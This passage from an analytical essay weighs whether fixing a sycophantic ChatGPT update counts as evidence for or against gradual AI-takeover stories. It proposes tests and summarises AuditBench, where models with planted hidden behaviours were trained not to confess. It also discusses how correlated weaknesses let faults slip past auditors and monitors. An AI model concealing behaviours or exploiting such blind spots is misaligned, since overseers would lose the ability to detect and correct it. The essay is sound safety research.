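| 90% | 88% | 67% |

People who start with the same view can therefore reach very different conclusions, and the dispute over the episode is largely about which reading of the stories is right. The texts support the higher figure, because Christiano and Cotra both wrote, years earlier, that people would notice and correct failures of this kind for a while. The figure should probably be a little below the alternative's 0.9, since Christiano also thought that everything might become a mess much sooner.

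The lower figure suits a different kind of pessimist, who expects companies to ignore early warnings. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI developers to OceanGate, a submersible company. OceanGate fired an employee who refused to authorise crewed tests without a scan of the hull for flaws. Anyone who expected AI companies always to behave like that should have been surprised that OpenAI gave way to its users so quickly, but not that it overrode its testers' concerns.

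The result also depends on how much of the episode someone counts. Suppose they also count that OpenAI's own checks let the update through, and would have given that a probability of 0.6 under the story and 0.4 under the alternative. Multiplying these by the first example's 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.42 and 0.36, so their belief in the story *rises* from 50% to 54%, which slightly favours the pessimists.

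Several quick corrections would count for more than a single one. Five independent episodes with a ratio of 0.78 each would lower someone's confidence in the story from 50% to 22%. But episodes at the same few companies, involving similar faults, are hardly independent. And in ARC's account, developers who keep hardening their measurements get a long clean record before a sudden failure. If someone expects the same successes whether the story or the alternative is true, the ratio is 1, so no number of successes will change their mind.

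### Whether anything could refute the stories

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with testable predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They give the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They were defending their own company's work and responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict a sudden catastrophe. Still, the charge seems to apply at least as well to a story in which AI succeeds for years before it fails.

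Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix lists ChatGPT's flattery among six pieces of evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human. They also say that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT‑1 and GPT‑5 because the company released them, observed problems and patched them.

A pessimist who counts the flattery as evidence for a story has to count its removal as evidence against that story. In the first example, a quick fix had a probability of 0.7 under the story and 0.9 under the alternative, so the lack of one had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If OpenAI had left the fault in place, belief in the story would have risen from 50% to 75%. Anyone who thinks the quick fix isn't evidence has to accept that a failure to fix the fault wouldn't have been evidence either. The same applies to optimists, who can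 claim the fix as evidence only if they would have counted a failure to fix the fault against their own view.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticises numerical estimates of the chance of extinction for a related reason. People may know that current AI systems can deceive in a laboratory, but they have no model that connects such findings to an unprecedented transition. In the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists put data on hospital cases into models they could test against actual deaths. The criticism also applies to the 0.7 and 0.9 here. Nobody has calculated them from a tested theory of how chatbots' faults develop into a loss of control, so they are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

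The gradual-failure stories have a better answer to the charge than it first appears, because they describe a transition and causes that people can look for. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely dangerous world has "very few humans who understand the most important domains". Researchers could check whether the people who approve chip designs or new drugs can still explain what they approve. In *What failure looks like*, he compares the checks on influence-seeking AI systems to immune systems, and says they depend on whoever runs them having some advantage in knowledge over the AI. An experiment could reduce that advantage step by step and record when the checks stop working.

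Carl Shulman made a rival prediction in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He doubted that the world could stay half out of control for long. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it immediately to make better-behaved AI and to undo most of the harm from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If that happened while AI systems were taking over most of the world's work, it would be strong evidence against Part I of Christiano's story.

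This shows that the stories have content, but they are still hard to refute. They give no date, so a believer can always say that the transition hasn't begun. Christiano doesn't expect people to agree on when the failure happened. He also lists the appearance of prosperity among the easily measured goals that AI systems would pursue, so the usual signs of success would be unreliable. In the comments, he said that the last period in which people could still act might be brief, so the decisive evidence could arrive too late to use. Believers could make the stories much easier to test by saying in advance how much of the economy, or of AI research, they expect AI systems to be running when people lose the ability to fix bad proxies.

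Optimists should make similar commitments. Anthropic's bumpers plan includes one, the hypothesis that a fairly small number of rounds of checking and retraining will probably produce a system with no remaining warning signs. Repeated failures of the same kind would count against that hypothesis. But success would be weak evidence for optimism, because Cotra also expects the warning signs to disappear, whether or not the model has become honest.

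### Tests that would separate the views

A test is good when the two sides give its result very different probabilities. One such test is whether kinds of sycophancy that nobody trained against became more common after a correction. The person whose belief fell to 44% might give an increase a probability of 0.6 under the story and 0.15 under the alternative. An increase would then raise their belief to 76%, and the lack of one would lower it to 27%. Either result would move them much further than the rollback did. The 0.6 is no higher because the story could be true without such an increase, if people never find the subtle forms.

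| Test | Result if ordinary correction keeps up | Result if people catch only the crude forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between users' and experts' ratings of the same answers, across model generations | Stays level or shrinks | Widens, especially after a correction |
| Sycophancy of kinds left out of the training, before and after a correction | Falls along with the kinds included | Stays level under filtering, rises under displacement |
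| Blind audits of models with planted subtle sycophancy | Auditors find subtle forms nearly as often as crude ones | Success drops as the forms become subtler or the models more capable |
| Old conversation logs searched with newer tools | Newer tools find little that older ones missed | Newer tools find a lot, and more with each model |
| Detection delay plotted against how hard the output is to check | Rises slowly, and less so as tools improve | Rises steeply, with some faults never found |

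#### Users' and experts' ratings

For the first test, users would rate answers to their own questions, and specialists with time to check would rate the same answers. Cheng and colleagues come close to the users' half of this test, and Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' verdicts with the correct answers. But neither team had users and specialists rate the same answers, and neither followed a commercial chatbot through several generations.

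The gap could also be misleading, because it would shrink if the specialists began to fall for the same answers as the users. Some of the questions should therefore be ones that later events will settle, such as whether the shopkeeper's second branch will make money.

#### Kinds of sycophancy left out of training

Chen and colleagues tested their corrected models on a benchmark that the AI agents never saw, but the training never rewarded those models for pleasing users. Williams and colleagues kept the reward for approval while filtering out harmful conversations, but their users were simulated.

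A developer could combine the two designs by training four copies of a commercial model. Two would learn from users' ratings and two would not, and one copy in each pair would also be trained against open flattery. If that training pushes sycophancy into other forms when approval still earns reward, then of the two copies that learn from ratings, the corrected one should show more of those other forms than the uncorrected one. The other pair should show no such increase. If the other forms fell in both corrected copies, the optimists would have good evidence that correcting one kind of sycophancy also reduces others.

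#### Blind audits

The third test is the closest to an existing study, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator talked to each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, its guesses included the correct behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

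The investigator reliably recognised models that flattered the user, even though the flattery was meant to be sensible and appropriate. It had much more trouble with models that deferred to users who were wrong, identifying them in only 17 of 64 runs. This rose to 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of conversations that the auditing tool Petri had held with the models.

One planted behaviour resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely noticed in ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the investigator a tool that makes a model write the *user's* next message. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version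 and 14 of 16 on another.

That is encouraging for optimists, but the tools helped least where pessimists expect the most trouble. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess, using the stricter of two methods. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on these models. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group.

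The benchmark doesn't include sycophancy that remained after a correction. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow training, and they acknowledge that this may make it easier to find than a fault that emerges more diffusely. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew this, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also probably more capable than the Llama 3.3 70B models it was questioning, so the benchmark doesn't test the situation Christiano worries about, in which the system under inspection is the more capable one.

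Some planted behaviours may also have been too weak to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports checking 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. One required a model to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts that should trigger it. Only seven of the 13 passed. The comparison model was Qwen3-14B, so the 13 were presumably the smaller Qwen versions. The Llama models in the main results all showed their behaviour more strongly than an untrained Llama did. Still, failing to find a behaviour that a model rarely shows is only a minor failure for an auditor.

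#### Old conversation logs

Newer tools can find faults in old records that passed every check at the time. ARC discusses an example from number theory, the Fermat test for whether a number *n* is prime. Someone picks a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. But a few numbers that are not prime also pass, whatever *a* is. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Repeating the test never shows that 561 is not prime, but better tests, which mathematicians found only in the 1970s, soon do. ARC uses the example to ask whether an AI system might be unable to tell good outcomes from faked evidence of them. An old test for sycophancy could have the same weakness as the Fermat test.

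A search of old logs could help distinguish filtering from displacement. Suppose, using invented figures, that the test a company used at the time detects sycophancy in 5% of a model's replies, and a newer test detects it in 15%, including all of those. The old test therefore missed sycophancy in 10% of replies. In the corrected model's replies, the old test detects only 1%. If the newer test detects 9%, the missed share has fallen to 8%, which suggests filtering. If it detects 13%, the missed share has risen to 12%, which suggests displacement. People would have to check a sample by hand for false alarms from the newer test.

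The test needs random samples of conversations with successive models, which the AI companies hold. The New York Times came closest to it when its reporters reviewed Bowen Wan's conversations with ChatGPT, but those came from one person, and the reporters chose them because she had died.

#### Detection delay

The three cases compared earlier are the closest thing to a data set for the last test, and even a longer list would leave out faults that nobody has found. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting faults in finished work, ranging from easy to hard to spot, and measuring how long reviewers take to notice each one.

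They could also estimate how many natural faults remain by having two teams search the same work separately. If one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain. This assumes that the teams miss faults independently, so if both tend to miss the same subtle ones, the true total is higher than 50.

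### Checks that fail together

The same assumption matters whenever developers rely on several checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one technique alone.

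Dung and Mai then compare seven existing alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF, a variant in which AI systems give the feedback, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so applying it to checks for sycophancy goes beyond their work. But the same reasoning applies, because a user's rating, an AI judge's score and an expert's quick reading all depend on a sycophantic answer *looking* worse than an honest one.

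A small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of having many checks. In the earlier example about Bowman's bumpers, six independent checks that each miss 30% of faults together miss only 0.07%. If each check still misses 30% of faults, but 10% of all faults are invisible to every check, the six together miss 10.0%, well over a hundred times as many. Three such checks would miss 11.0%, so doubling their number helps very little.

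Adding a weak check of a different kind can therefore be better than adding a strong one of the same kind. Suppose a developer has an AI judge that misses 10% of sycophantic answers. A second judge from the same family also misses 10%, but it misses 80% of the answers the first one missed, so 8% get past both. Following up on what happened to users who took the advice might miss 30%, but if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, only 3% get past both. Dung and Mai similarly recommend giving extra priority to research on techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest. For the tests above, this would mean not using the same AI judge for all three of the ratings, the audits and the old logs.

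Checks with different weaknesses can lose their independence when one investigator uses them together. In AuditBench, the Petri summaries helped the investigator find deference but made it worse at noticing models that cared strongly about animal welfare. It identified those models in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 of 64 without them. With the summaries, it also questioned the models about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri. A developer with several auditors would probably learn more if each finished its own search before reading the others' findings.
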